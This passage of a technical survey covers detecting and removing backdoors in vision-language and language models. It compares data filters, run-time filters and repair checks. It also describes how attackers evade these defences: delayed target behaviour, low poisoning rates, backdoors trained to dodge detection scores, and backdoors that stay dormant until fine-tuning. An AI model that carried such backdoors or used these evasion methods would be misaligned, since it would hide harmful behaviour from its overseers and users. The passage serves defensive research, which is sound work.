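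The TCAP filter detects poisoned examples from how the model divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. Poisoned examples shift this division sharply in a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. TCAP finds the heads in the later layers that best separate the examples into groups, then combines their votes on each example, giving more weight to reliable heads. Against the Blended attack, retraining after filtering left attack success rates below 7% in 14 of 15 combinations of model and data set, and at 15.62% in the other. The filter also caught every example with the text trigger "Hello!".

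In *Beyond Static Cues*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) track the model over the first five tokens of its answer instead of only one. Their filter, EVO-Detect, measures attention and how the predicted next token changes when the model sees only the image or only the text. If a patch controls the answer, removing the question should make little difference, while removing the image should change the answer completely. The filter compares these measurements with those from 64 trusted examples. It also uses harmless but unusual examples, such as noisy pictures, to avoid flagging inputs just because they are odd.

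The next table gives percentages averaged over two models and four data sets. "Both" means that the backdoor activates only when a visual and a text trigger appear together.

| Filter before retraining | ASR, visual trigger | ASR, text trigger | ASR, both | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 74.9 |
| BYE | 69.7 | 83.4 | 81.3 | 70.0 |
| TCAP | 36.0 | 43.4 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
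| EVO-Detect | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 74.4 |

TCAP's own paper, by Liu and colleagues, reported an ASR of 0% for a text prefix on the ScienceQA data set with Qwen3-VL, but Huang and colleagues found 21.4% using the same data set and model family. The two groups may have used different trigger phrases or settings, but the gap fits a pattern in which each new filter beats the previous one by a wide margin in tests designed by its own developers. EVO-Detect, the newest of the three, has not yet been tested by another group.

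An attacker can also delay the target behaviour until after the tokens that EVO-Detect monitors. With a combined trigger and a delay of seven tokens, the ASR after filtering was 43.3%. Monitoring 12 tokens reduced it to 3.3%, but the defender would have to know that the attacker might delay the behaviour. EVO-Detect takes about four seconds per example, or roughly seven hours for the 6,218 examples that Rong and colleagues took from ScienceQA. BYE and TCAP take about half as long.

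#### Filtering before any training

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, avoid the training run on poisoned data. They use a trusted CLIP model to find the ten images most similar to each training image, then check whether the accompanying texts are similar too. With $e(y)$ as CLIP's embedding of text $y$ and $N(i)$ as the ten neighbours of example $i$, the score is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e(y_i)^{\top} e(y_j)$$

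If a picture of a dog comes with the text "you have been hacked lol", the texts of neighbouring pictures will mostly be about dogs, so the score will be low. TraceGuard makes the same comparison starting from the text. It also looks for phrases that recur across unrelated images and phrases whose removal makes a text fit its neighbours better. It ranks the examples in several ways and removes those near the top of several rankings. The defender does not have to know how much of the data is poisoned.

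Across 19 attacks, nine of them on models that write text, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the filtered data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 cases. However, in an attack on an image-text matching model, the attack success rate stayed above 90% even though the filter removed 91% of the poisoned examples.

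Low poisoning rates are a more serious weakness. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at every rate below 5% that they tried. BYE and TCAP may have a similar problem, since both look for a distinct group of unusual examples and their main tests used 10% poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, so an attacker may do best to hide a few hundred in a large data set. TraceGuard also removes 5% to 20% of the examples from data that contains no poison.

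#### Training safely on poisoned data

Xun and colleagues leave the poisoned examples in the data and change how the model is trained. Their method, RobustIT, trains only the connector and the text embeddings. It randomly flips and recolours the images, drops words from the text or replaces them with synonyms, and penalises the model if its features change much as a result. This makes it harder for the model to learn a trigger that depends on an exact pattern. The method also suppresses the connector's most active channels during training.

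RobustIT was tested on Otter, whose language component has about one billion parameters, against seven attacks that each poisoned 1% of the data. On captions for one set of photographs, the attack success rate was at most 0.8% for six attacks and 3.4% for the other, and caption quality was usually slightly better than with ordinary training. Training took 14% longer and needed no clean data.

RobustIT may lower clean performance more when used against other attacks. When Li and colleagues tested it against the MP-Nav attack, it reduced the attack's success by 94 percentage points, about as much as TraceGuard did, but it lowered clean performance by 37 points, compared with 14 for TraceGuard.

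## Filtering at run time with the weights left alone

A defender who cannot retrain or edit a model can still intervene each time someone uses it. Run-time filters check the model's attention, activations or output probabilities for signs of a trigger, then hide part of the input, replace part of the output or reject the query. A neural polarizer can similarly flag images on which its two answers disagree. Run-time filtering requires no fine-tuning of the suspect model but slows every query.

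### Hiding image tokens that draw too much attention

Two filters for vision-language models rely, like BYE, on the abnormal attention that a trigger in an image attracts. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) finds the image tokens that attract this attention and blanks them out. Let $A^{\ell}_{ij}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to image token $j$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over the attention heads. In a sequence of $T$ tokens, only token $j$ and the tokens after it can attend to $j$, so the average attention it receives is

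$$v^{\ell}_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} A^{\ell}_{ij}$$

For each query, PurMM works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image and the question, and calculate $v^{\ell}_j$ for every image token at every layer.
2. At each layer, split the image tokens into two clusters by this value and mark the cluster with the higher average.
3. Select every token marked in the deeper half of the layers. Select a token marked only in earlier layers if it is next to one of these in the image.
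4. Set the embeddings of the selected tokens to zero and generate the answer again.

Step 3 prioritizes the deeper layers because attention in the early layers of backdoored models looked much the same with and without a trigger. PurMM needs access to the model's attention weights and image embeddings, but no clean data or reference model.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with a small black square in the centre of the image as the trigger. Clean utility is percent accuracy on ScienceQA and IconQA, which are sets of questions about images, and the CIDEr score on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

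| Model and data set | ASR before | ASR after | Clean utility before | Clean utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 99.55 | 0.84 | 87.26 | 84.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, IconQA | 84.40 | 4.04 | 82.30 | 80.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Flickr30k | 83.00 | 5.40 | 71.23 | 66.22 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, ScienceQA | 97.47 | 8.53 | 97.92 | 90.33 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, IconQA | 93.07 | 31.52 | 97.21 | 93.94 |
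| InternVL2.5-8B, Flickr30k | 85.50 | 27.30 | 47.84 | 46.19 |

The filter often recovers the correct answer as well as blocking the attacker's. On triggered ScienceQA images, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 0.35% to 83.94%. ZIP, an older method that blurs the image and regenerates it with a diffusion model, left attack success rates of 20% to 77% in the same tests and usually reduced performance on clean inputs more than the filter did.

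PurMM has no false-alarm rate because it does not test whether an image contains a trigger. Step 2 marks some tokens in every image, so even clean images lose some content, which explains the drop in clean utility. The attacks used only small local triggers. Placing two or three of them in one image raised the ASR to at most 3.57%, but a trigger that covers the whole image might not produce a small cluster of tokens to remove.

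CleanSight, a test-time attention purification method introduced in a March 2026 paper, checks for a trigger before it removes anything. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, found that a backdoored LLaVA stopped giving the attacker's answer when they forced it to spread its attention evenly over the image, although the trigger's pixels were still there.

CleanSight measures how much attention the last token pays to the image compared with the user's text. For head $h$ at layer $\ell$, with $\alpha_j$ as the attention to token $j$, the ratio is

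$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}\alpha_j^{\ell,h}}$$

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it uses layers 10 to 12, where information from the image starts to influence the text. With 32 heads per layer, this gives a list $s$ of 96 ratios. The defender calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each ratio on 200 clean examples, then scores each new query by its distance from them:

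$$d(s) = \left\|\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\|_2$$

CleanSight flags a query if it scores higher than 99% of the clean examples. It then hides every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of any head's attention at the last of the three layers. These tokens stay hidden from all later layers for the rest of the answer.

This threshold is so low that a head spreading 6% of its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens would cause CleanSight to hide all of them. The model can still answer, probably because the earlier layers have already passed on much of what the image shows. But a false alarm can make its answers less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every input without checking for a trigger, accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell by 9 to 14 percentage points.

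CleanSight kept the ASR at or below 4.74% across four data sets and six attacks. On VQAv2, at the poisoning rate used in the main tests, it flagged all the triggered images in three attacks and 2% to 5% of the clean ones. Backdoors trained to keep attention close to normal succeeded on at most 7.4% of triggered images. On Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the ASR fell to zero for three attacks and accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points.

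Zhang and colleagues describe the filtered model's performance on clean inputs as almost identical to the unfiltered model's. This is true of most of their results, but for the VLOOD attack on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.54% to 53.26%.

Subtler attacks are also harder to detect. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often CleanSight gives a triggered image a higher score than a clean one. It did so at least 99% of the time for four attacks, but TrojVLM and VLOOD, which both leave most of the normal answer intact, brought the rate down to 85% and 89%. They also present a new attack that CleanSight detects little better than chance, so the absence of flags is poor evidence that a model is clean.

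Neither filter removes text tokens, so neither is designed for a trigger in the user's text. EVO-Detect, by Huang and colleagues, also handles text triggers, but it takes four seconds per example, which would be a long delay for a user waiting for a short caption.

### When a one-off repair becomes cheaper

Yang and colleagues compared both filters with OrthoPurify, their method for deleting suspicious directions from the connector's weight update. They ran all three on the same backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B models and 512 photographs. Attack success rates (ASRs) are in percent.

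| Defence | BadNets ASR | TrojVLM ASR | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41 | 100.0 | 1.47 s |
| PurMM | 0 | 50.0 | 4.69 s |
| CleanSight | 0 | 11.7 | 2.20 s |
| OrthoPurify | 0 | 0 | 1.47 s |

PurMM more than triples the time per query, partly because it generates the answer twice. CleanSight increases it by half. Both methods must read attention weights that fast inference software normally does not store, which probably accounts for some of the delay.

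CleanSight's paper reported an ASR of 0% for TrojVLM on the same image dataset. The two papers share several authors, so a faulty reimplementation of CleanSight is unlikely to explain the gap. The attacker poisoned half of the training data in the earlier test and probably a tenth in the later one. The lower poisoning rate may have produced a backdoor that disturbs attention less.

If a repair takes $C$ seconds, and a filter lengthens each query from $t_0$ to $t_f$ seconds, the repair takes less time in total after

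$$n = \frac{C}{t_f - t_0}$$

queries. OrthoPurify takes about 50 seconds, so it breaks even with PurMM after $50/(4.692-1.469) \approx 16$ queries and with CleanSight after $50/(2.202-1.469) \approx 68$.

These counts leave out the time to collect clean examples, which both OrthoPurify and CleanSight need, and the time to calibrate CleanSight. They also apply only if the backdoor is known to be in the connector. If it could be anywhere in the model and the repair took an hour, the break-even points would rise to about 1,100 and 4,900 queries. A service handling one query per second would pass the higher number in under 90 minutes.

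### Replacing suspicious tokens as a language model writes

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early run-time filter for models that write text, uses a second model to check the suspect model's output. This works because, when a trigger is present, a backdoored model gives the attacker's words a much higher probability than a model without that backdoor would.

The second model, called the reference, can be less capable than the suspect one but has to divide text into the same tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. CleanGen repeats four steps until the answer is complete:

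1. The suspect model writes four tokens.
2. The reference model reads all four in one pass and calculates its own probability for each.
3. Each token $x_t$ gets a suspicion score, which is the suspect model's probability divided by the reference model's:

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

4. At the first token with a score of 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and any after it. The reference model chooses a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there.

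If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 90% and the reference gives it 2%, the score is 45 and CleanGen replaces the token. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so CleanGen never replaces a token if the reference gives it more than 5%. CleanGen could therefore miss some target behaviours, such as a refusal that the reference could also plausibly generate.

In tests on five backdoored models with 7 billion parameters, CleanGen reduced the ASR from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%, while MT-Bench scores fell by at most 0.04 points. On ordinary prompts, it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens. The reference model can also have a backdoor if a different attacker planted it. With such references, the ASR was at most 5%.

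Generation took 1.3 times as long on average and 1.5 times in the worst case. The number of tokens per round, $k$, is a compromise. Suppose that CleanGen replaces each token with probability $q$. A round then adds an average of $(1-(1-q)^k)/q$ tokens to the answer and takes $k$ passes through the suspect model and one through the reference. If all passes take equally long, generation slows down by a factor of

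$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

Li, Xu and colleagues measured $q=0.089$, which gives a factor of 2 for $k=1$, 1.43 for $k=4$ and 2.21 for $k=20$. The measured factors were somewhat lower, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. CleanGen calls the reference model too often when rounds are small, and generates too many tokens that it then discards when they are large. The defender also needs memory for the second model.

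Later tests of CleanGen had mixed results. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that CleanGen reduced the ASR of three attacks on Llama 2 from between 90% and 99.6% to zero. That test used the same base model with a clean LoRA adapter for the same task as the reference model, and the paper limits its conclusion to defenders who have such a reference. Against backdoors that bias a model's opinions on a topic, Das and colleagues found that CleanGen brought the model closer to its original stance than CROW did, but might not restore it fully.

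Obidov and colleagues got far worse results when they tested CleanGen on 75 backdoored LoRA adapters. The target behaviour stayed active on 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. With one model, Vicuna-13B, CleanGen also raised the share of harmful requests answered without a trigger from 12% to 52%, possibly because the reference model was more likely to answer such requests. The choice of reference model therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a defender without a trusted model for the same task should not expect the results in CleanGen's own paper.

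### Rejecting prompts that contain a trigger

LoRAScan, the detector that Obidov and colleagues tested on those adapters, stops a suspicious prompt before the model answers it. It is meant for a trusted base model with a downloaded adapter, and it needs the adapter as a separate component.

In a LoRA adapter, an activation first passes through the matrix $A$, which reduces it to a short list of numbers. LoRAScan measures the size of this list for every token in the prompt. Let $M_m$ be the largest size at place $m$ in the model, and $\bar a_m$ the average over the prompt. The spike score is

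$$s_m = M_m \log\left(1+\frac{M_m}{\bar a_m}\right)$$

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, each with an activation of size 2. The score is $2\log 2 = 1.4$. If one token's activation rises to 6, the average becomes 2.2 and the score becomes $6\log(1+6/2.2) = 7.9$. The score is therefore highest when a few tokens produce much larger activations than the rest, as triggers did in these adapters.

To set up the detector, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts and finds the 5% of places where the score varies least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan standardises and averages the scores at these places, and rejects the prompt if the result is too far above the median for the ordinary prompts. The defender doesn't need triggered examples or a guess at the attacker's aim.

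LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and 3.41% of 12,475 clean ones. That false-alarm rate is much higher than the roughly 0.1% its threshold would give if clean scores were normally distributed, so the defender should measure the rate on their own data. The filter doesn't change the answers to prompts it accepts, but users get no answer to a rejected prompt, even if they included the trigger by accident.

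LoRAScan took 12 seconds to set up and about 30 milliseconds to screen each prompt. ONION, an older filter that looks for words that make a text less fluent, took 14 milliseconds per prompt but caught only 72.10% of triggered prompts. The attacks all used words or phrases as triggers, so it is unclear whether LoRAScan would detect a writing style used as a trigger throughout a prompt. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to train an adapter that produces smaller spikes.

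### When to filter instead of repairing

Run-time filtering is a good choice for a model that someone will use only briefly. CleanSight would add about 37 seconds to the captioning of 50 photographs, which is less time than OrthoPurify takes to repair the connector. Filtering is also useful when the defender cannot change the weights, for example because a customer has approved one exact file and verifies its checksum. PurMM and CleanSight can also be used when the connector's original weights, which OrthoPurify needs, are unavailable.

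For a language model with a suspect adapter, filtering adds too little time per query to be a good reason to avoid it. At 30 milliseconds per prompt, LoRAScan could screen 16,000 prompts in the roughly eight minutes that the dummy-backdoor repair took, although the two tests used different GPUs. False alarms are a bigger drawback, since a service with 10,000 clean prompts a day would wrongly reject about 340 of them.

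A filter can also protect users while the defender prepares a repair. The prompts it flags may contain the real trigger, which NEEDLE requires. DUP combines a detector with a repair in this way, but nobody appears to have tried this with LoRAScan and NEEDLE.

If someone removes the filter, the backdoor works as well as before, because the weights have not changed. This can easily happen by accident, such as when a company moves the model to faster software that does not provide attention weights, or when someone copies the model file without the code around it. Further fine-tuning may also shift the model's normal attention and activations, so the defender would have to recalibrate CleanSight or LoRAScan after every update.

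## Checking whether the backdoor is gone

A repair can leave the backdoor in place, damage the rest of the model, or do both. A low attack success rate (ASR) does not rule out either problem, so the defender needs several tests. It makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Put each known or suspected trigger into a set of prompts and measure the ASR.
2. Run the same prompts without the trigger and count how often the target behaviour appears anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this share the false trigger rate.
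3. Measure capability, both on the model's own task and on a broader exam.
4. Send the model harmful requests without a trigger and count how many it refuses.
5. Compare the model's output probabilities on clean prompts before and after the repair.

If the trigger still works at step 1, the defender can skip the other steps and try another repair. The defender should also compare each result with the results from the model before the repair and, if possible, from a clean reference model.

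Comparing the repaired model with the original matters most when the target behaviour is answering harmful requests. In *BackdoorLLM*, backdoored versions of Mistral-7B answered an average of 89% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but the original Mistral-7B answered 83% of them. A perfect repair could therefore leave an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 90% and 16%, so most of the ASR was due to the backdoor.

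The usual ASR has a similar problem for image classifiers, because it includes images that already belong to the target class. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) also counted how often the trigger changed an answer to the target class. For an older attack on a two-class medical data set, the usual ASR was 57%, but the trigger changed the answer for only 1.9% of images from the other class.

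Step 1 should include partial triggers, similar words and different positions as well as the exact trigger, because variants can also activate a backdoor. Li and colleagues, who developed the DeCNIP repair, found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference and that other trigger words also produced harmful responses. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If a variant also works on a clean reference model, it is an ordinary jailbreak and not evidence of a backdoor.

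Steps 3 and 4 can reveal serious damage. Step 3 cannot replace step 4 because an exam such as MMLU does not measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. In their survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues tested Antidote, which prunes the weights it identifies as harmful. On one backdoored 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Antidote raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 64% to 98% when the trigger was present, and from 4% to 88% when it was absent. Even NEEDLE, which is meant to protect refusal, made one of its two test models somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests.

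Step 5 needs no labels. The defender can measure the repaired model's average KL divergence from the suspect model on clean prompts, as Kim and colleagues did to compare NEEDLE with other repairs. A large shift can reveal side effects that an exam misses, and the defender can read the responses that changed most. A small shift is not evidence that the backdoor is gone, because an unrepaired model would score zero.

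### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

BackdoorLLM is a public collection of attacks, test data and defences for text-generating language models. The BackdoorLLM paper tests eight attacks on models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B. Five of the attacks poison fine-tuning data, and BadEdit edits the weights directly. The other two do not have to change the weights, so repairing the weights cannot remove them. One adds vectors to the activations while the model runs, and the other hides a malicious reasoning step in a prompt's worked examples.

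The target behaviours include biased opinions, toxic text, wrong answers to mathematics problems, refusal of ordinary requests and compliance with harmful ones. The tests of defences are much narrower, covering only the five data-poisoning attacks, two target behaviours and one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the average ASR over the five attacks, in percent. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, and decoding is how the model chooses each token.

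| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Answering harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09 | 96.14 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.99 | 83.82 |
| Quantization | 81.50 | 83.03 |
| Pruning | 27.20 | 85.66 |
| Changed decoding | 18.05 | 83.57 |
| CleanGen | 0.09 | 42.22 |
| CROW | 4.66 | 85.62 |

The 96.14% figure appears to be a mistake. The five results behind it are identical to those for a sentiment task elsewhere in the paper. That part of the paper gives the average for harmful requests as 84.24%. If 84.24% is correct, every defence except CleanGen had almost no effect on this behaviour.

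A defender who tested only one behaviour would find CROW excellent if they chose refusal and useless if they chose the other. The average over both would be about 45%, which is far from the result for either. Averages over attacks can be just as misleading. Clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR of one refusal backdoor from 98.99% to 11.20%, but left another at 70.11%. Min and colleagues, who developed CROW, reported an average of 66% after clean fine-tuning for what appear to be the same refusal backdoors, so the settings also affect the result. A defender should look at the worst result in a benchmark as well as the average.

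### How a low ASR can mislead

A small test can easily miss a backdoor that still works occasionally. If the true ASR is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an attack fails in all 200 trials, its true success rate could still be about 1.5%. With 99 trials, it could be about 3%. At a rate of 1.5%, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the defender would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

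The lowest non-zero ASR that Iwahana and colleagues reported, 1.01%, comes from a single successful attack and is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.7%.

Some researchers detected refusals by searching each response for certain keywords, and counted every other response as a successful attack. This method can overcount or undercount successful attacks. Gibberish counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, while a response that begins "I'm sorry" and then gives the harmful instructions may count as a refusal. A defender should read a sample of responses from both categories.

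A test that measures only the attacker's intended behaviour can miss a backdoor that causes a different one. In their survey, Li and colleagues reproduced an attack intended to make models write negatively about Joe Biden. None of the responses counted as negative, so the ASR for the intended behaviour was zero, but about 70% were positive, compared with at most 0.5% on similar topics. This reversal may be due to how another language model had written the poisoned examples.

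A repair can also attach the trigger to a different behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents that use software tools, planting a known backdoor in a model that already had another. This alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now caused the newly planted action, such as deleting a file instead of transferring money. The ASR for the original action could then be zero even though the trigger still controlled the agent.

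To detect this, Huang and colleagues trained their backdoored agents to write a particular phrase when they recognised a trigger, and counted that phrase separately from the harmful action. Real backdoors rarely produce such a phrase, so a defender who has the trigger can compare the model's whole response with and without it, and investigate any large change.

### Backdoors in the embedding layer

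Many repairs change only certain weights and can miss a backdoor stored elsewhere. In their May 2026 survey, Li and colleagues tested this with EmbedX, an attack that hides its trigger in the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. They backdoored three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, labelling film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and sorting news stories by topic (AGNews). Each backdoor had three trigger tokens, all of which worked every time.

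The researchers then tried two repairs that do not require knowing the trigger. Safe LoRA, which repairs LoRA adapters, needs a base model and a safety-trained version of it. It uses the difference between their weights to estimate which changes are consistent with safe behaviour. In the adapter layers that deviate most from this estimate, about half of them in these tests, it keeps only the part of the update that fits. The results, in percent, were:

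| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, SST-2 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-1B, AGNews | 90.5 | 83.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama-3B, SST-2 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 100 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3B, AGNews | 91.5 | 86.5 | 100 | 80.2 |
| Qwen-4B, SST-2 | 96.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen-4B, AGNews | 90.0 | 58.0 | 100 | 99.8 |

Safe LoRA removed the backdoor in only one of the six cases. In the last case, accuracy fell by 32 points while the backdoor kept working.

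Antidote did no better. Its test included a third task, DBpedia, which made nine combinations of model and task. The ASR hardly changed in any of the six combinations with Llama models. On Qwen-4B, it fell by 37 points on AGNews and by 55 on DBpedia. Accuracy on DBpedia also fell, from 48% to 37.5%, so part of the improvement may come from the model becoming less capable. The AGNews result is harder to interpret because accuracy before the repair was 50.5%, compared with 90% for the same model and task in the Safe LoRA test.

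Neither method changes the embedding layer. Safe LoRA changes only the adapter, and Antidote prunes only the matrices in later layers. The one success with Safe LoRA suggests that a repair can sometimes block the path from the embedding to the answer, but a defender cannot rely on this.

A defender with the original model can check the embedding layer. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a check from the work on Fine-mixing that measures how far fine-tuning moved each token's embedding and divides the distance by the logarithm of the token's frequency. In BERT, trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. The defender could then reset the outliers to their original values. An attacker who knows about the check could try to keep the embedding changes small.

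Li and colleagues also tested BEAT, a detector for triggered inputs designed for backdoors that disable refusal, on the EmbedX models. The results show how a summary score can hide a failure. On one model, BEAT scored 92.6% on AUROC, which averages performance over all possible thresholds. But with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, it caught only 1% of triggered ones.

### Backdoors that become active during fine-tuning

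The poisoned image encoders in Jin and colleagues' November 2026 paper pass ordinary tests because their backdoor is dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder. Fine-tuning activates it even if all the user's data is clean. The attack success rate (ASR) then reached up to 97%, and was on average 57 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning. Earlier attacks of this type often failed when the user fine-tuned the whole encoder.

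In one test, the attacker and the user had different sets of satellite and aerial photographs. After the user's fine-tuning, the trigger changed the answer to "parking lot" for 87% of the images that showed something else. The attacker has to anticipate the user's task and target class, so the same encoder might not be dangerous in an unrelated application.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences, including Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. Six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably without a large loss of accuracy or stopped working after clean fine-tuning. CLIP-Inspector detected and repaired the backdoor, but only in CLIP models.

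A check before fine-tuning is therefore not enough. The defender could also fine-tune a disposable copy on the planned task and test it, and should repeat the tests on the final model. Jin and colleagues studied image classification, so it is uncertain whether such a backdoor would survive when an encoder becomes part of a model that writes text.

### Whether a removed backdoor can return

To test how easily an attacker could restore a backdoor, Yang and colleagues, who developed OrthoPurify, fine-tuned repaired LLaVA-1.5-7B models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Fifty were enough to return models repaired by fine-pruning or CLP to a high attack success rate (ASR). The ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired by OrthoPurify, which suggests that OrthoPurify had removed more of the backdoor. The test did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so it is unclear how close OrthoPurify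 came to removing the backdoor completely.

This test provides little evidence about ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, which does not teach the trigger again. In a related experiment in their survey, Li and colleagues trained backdoored models on 50 examples of refusals. The ASR fell from 56% to 6% in one model but rose from 82% to 88% in another and from 64% to 72% in a third. Those rises amount to only three and four of the 50 test prompts, so they may be due to chance and are weak evidence that this training strengthens a backdoor. The experiment is good evidence, though, that such training often fails to remove one.

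Huang and colleagues found signs that a backdoor can leave traces after the harmful behaviour stops. When they trained the planted backdoor away, the original one usually disappeared too. The original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that trained the agent simply to complete the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs that trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the malicious action.

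Huang and colleagues then examined one repaired model with a method that estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely. The model responded normally to the original trigger, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the ten most likely at some intermediate layers. They calibrated the method on examples from the backdoor and repair training, which may have made those words more prominent. They did not test whether later fine-tuning could turn these traces back into harmful behaviour. Until someone does, it is safest to repeat the tests after every further round of training.

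### When no trigger is known

Researchers can measure the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the trigger, but a real defender usually can't because they don't know what the trigger is. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) points out that a backdoored model can appear to work perfectly if the trigger never occurs in the validation data.

One option is to plant test backdoors and see whether the repair removes them. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect. But two backdoors that produced fixed sentences largely survived the removal of the other kinds,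 with an average attack success rate near 100%.

Huang and colleagues found similar gaps in agents with several backdoors. Removing one known backdoor cleared 52 of the 60 others. A defender has good reason to distrust a repair if a test backdoor survives it, but an unknown backdoor may remain even when the test backdoor disappears.

#### Reading the weights

Khilar looks for traces of the trigger in the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's. The method measures how strongly this weight update acts on each token in the vocabulary. Because clean fine-tuning also affects some tokens much more than others, it compares token $t$'s score $s_t$ with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ from about five clean fine-tuned models:

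$$z_t = \frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The highest-scoring candidate among 49,152 tokens for the trigger "Quartz ledger:" was "ledger". On two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The defender never has to run the suspect model but needs the base model and the clean fine-tuned ones.

The method has not been shown to work on models much larger than a billion parameters. An attacker who trained the backdoor to lower its detection score avoided detection completely, and the trigger still worked every time. Resetting all the weights the method examines to their original values left an ASR of 97%, so changing the weights where traces of a backdoor are found may not remove it.

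#### Comparing activations

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that needs neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. The defender takes a clean reference model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With $h^{s}_{\ell}(x)$ and $h^{r}_{\ell}(x)$ as the two models' activations at layer $\ell$, the training minimises

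$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\big\|h^{r}_{\ell}(x_i)-h^{s}_{\ell}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its response to a trigger absent from these prompts. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the ones where their outputs still differ most.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts, using a score that is 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top of the list. The score for the Harry Potter backdoor was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The score for a backdoor triggered by a fixed string was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. These results depend on the prompts, and the researchers deliberately included some related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. This is more plausible for a popular book series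 than for an obscure topic.

A defender with one GPU would probably have to train the reference with LoRA. The method also finds unusual behaviour that is not a backdoor, such as censorship of political topics, so a person has to judge what the highest-ranked prompts mean.

#### What a clean result means

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor triggered by a fixed string. At the detection rate in its tests, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would probably catch about nine of them. If it raised no false alarms, about one of the 991 models that passed would still have a backdoor. But if the triggers were topics or writing styles, the scanner might catch none of them, and a model that passed would be just as likely to have a backdoor as before the scan. When a model passes a test, a defender can only conclude that it probably lacks the kinds of backdoor the test is known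 to find.

There may be no test that finds every kind of backdoor. Khilar summarises work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved that an attacker can plant backdoors in certain simple networks that no efficient examination of the weights can detect. The proof makes standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and it assumes that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites Kaneko, who argues that a backdoor learned from poisoned fine-tuning data is different, because if training can find the trigger rule, a defender with the weights can reconstruct it.

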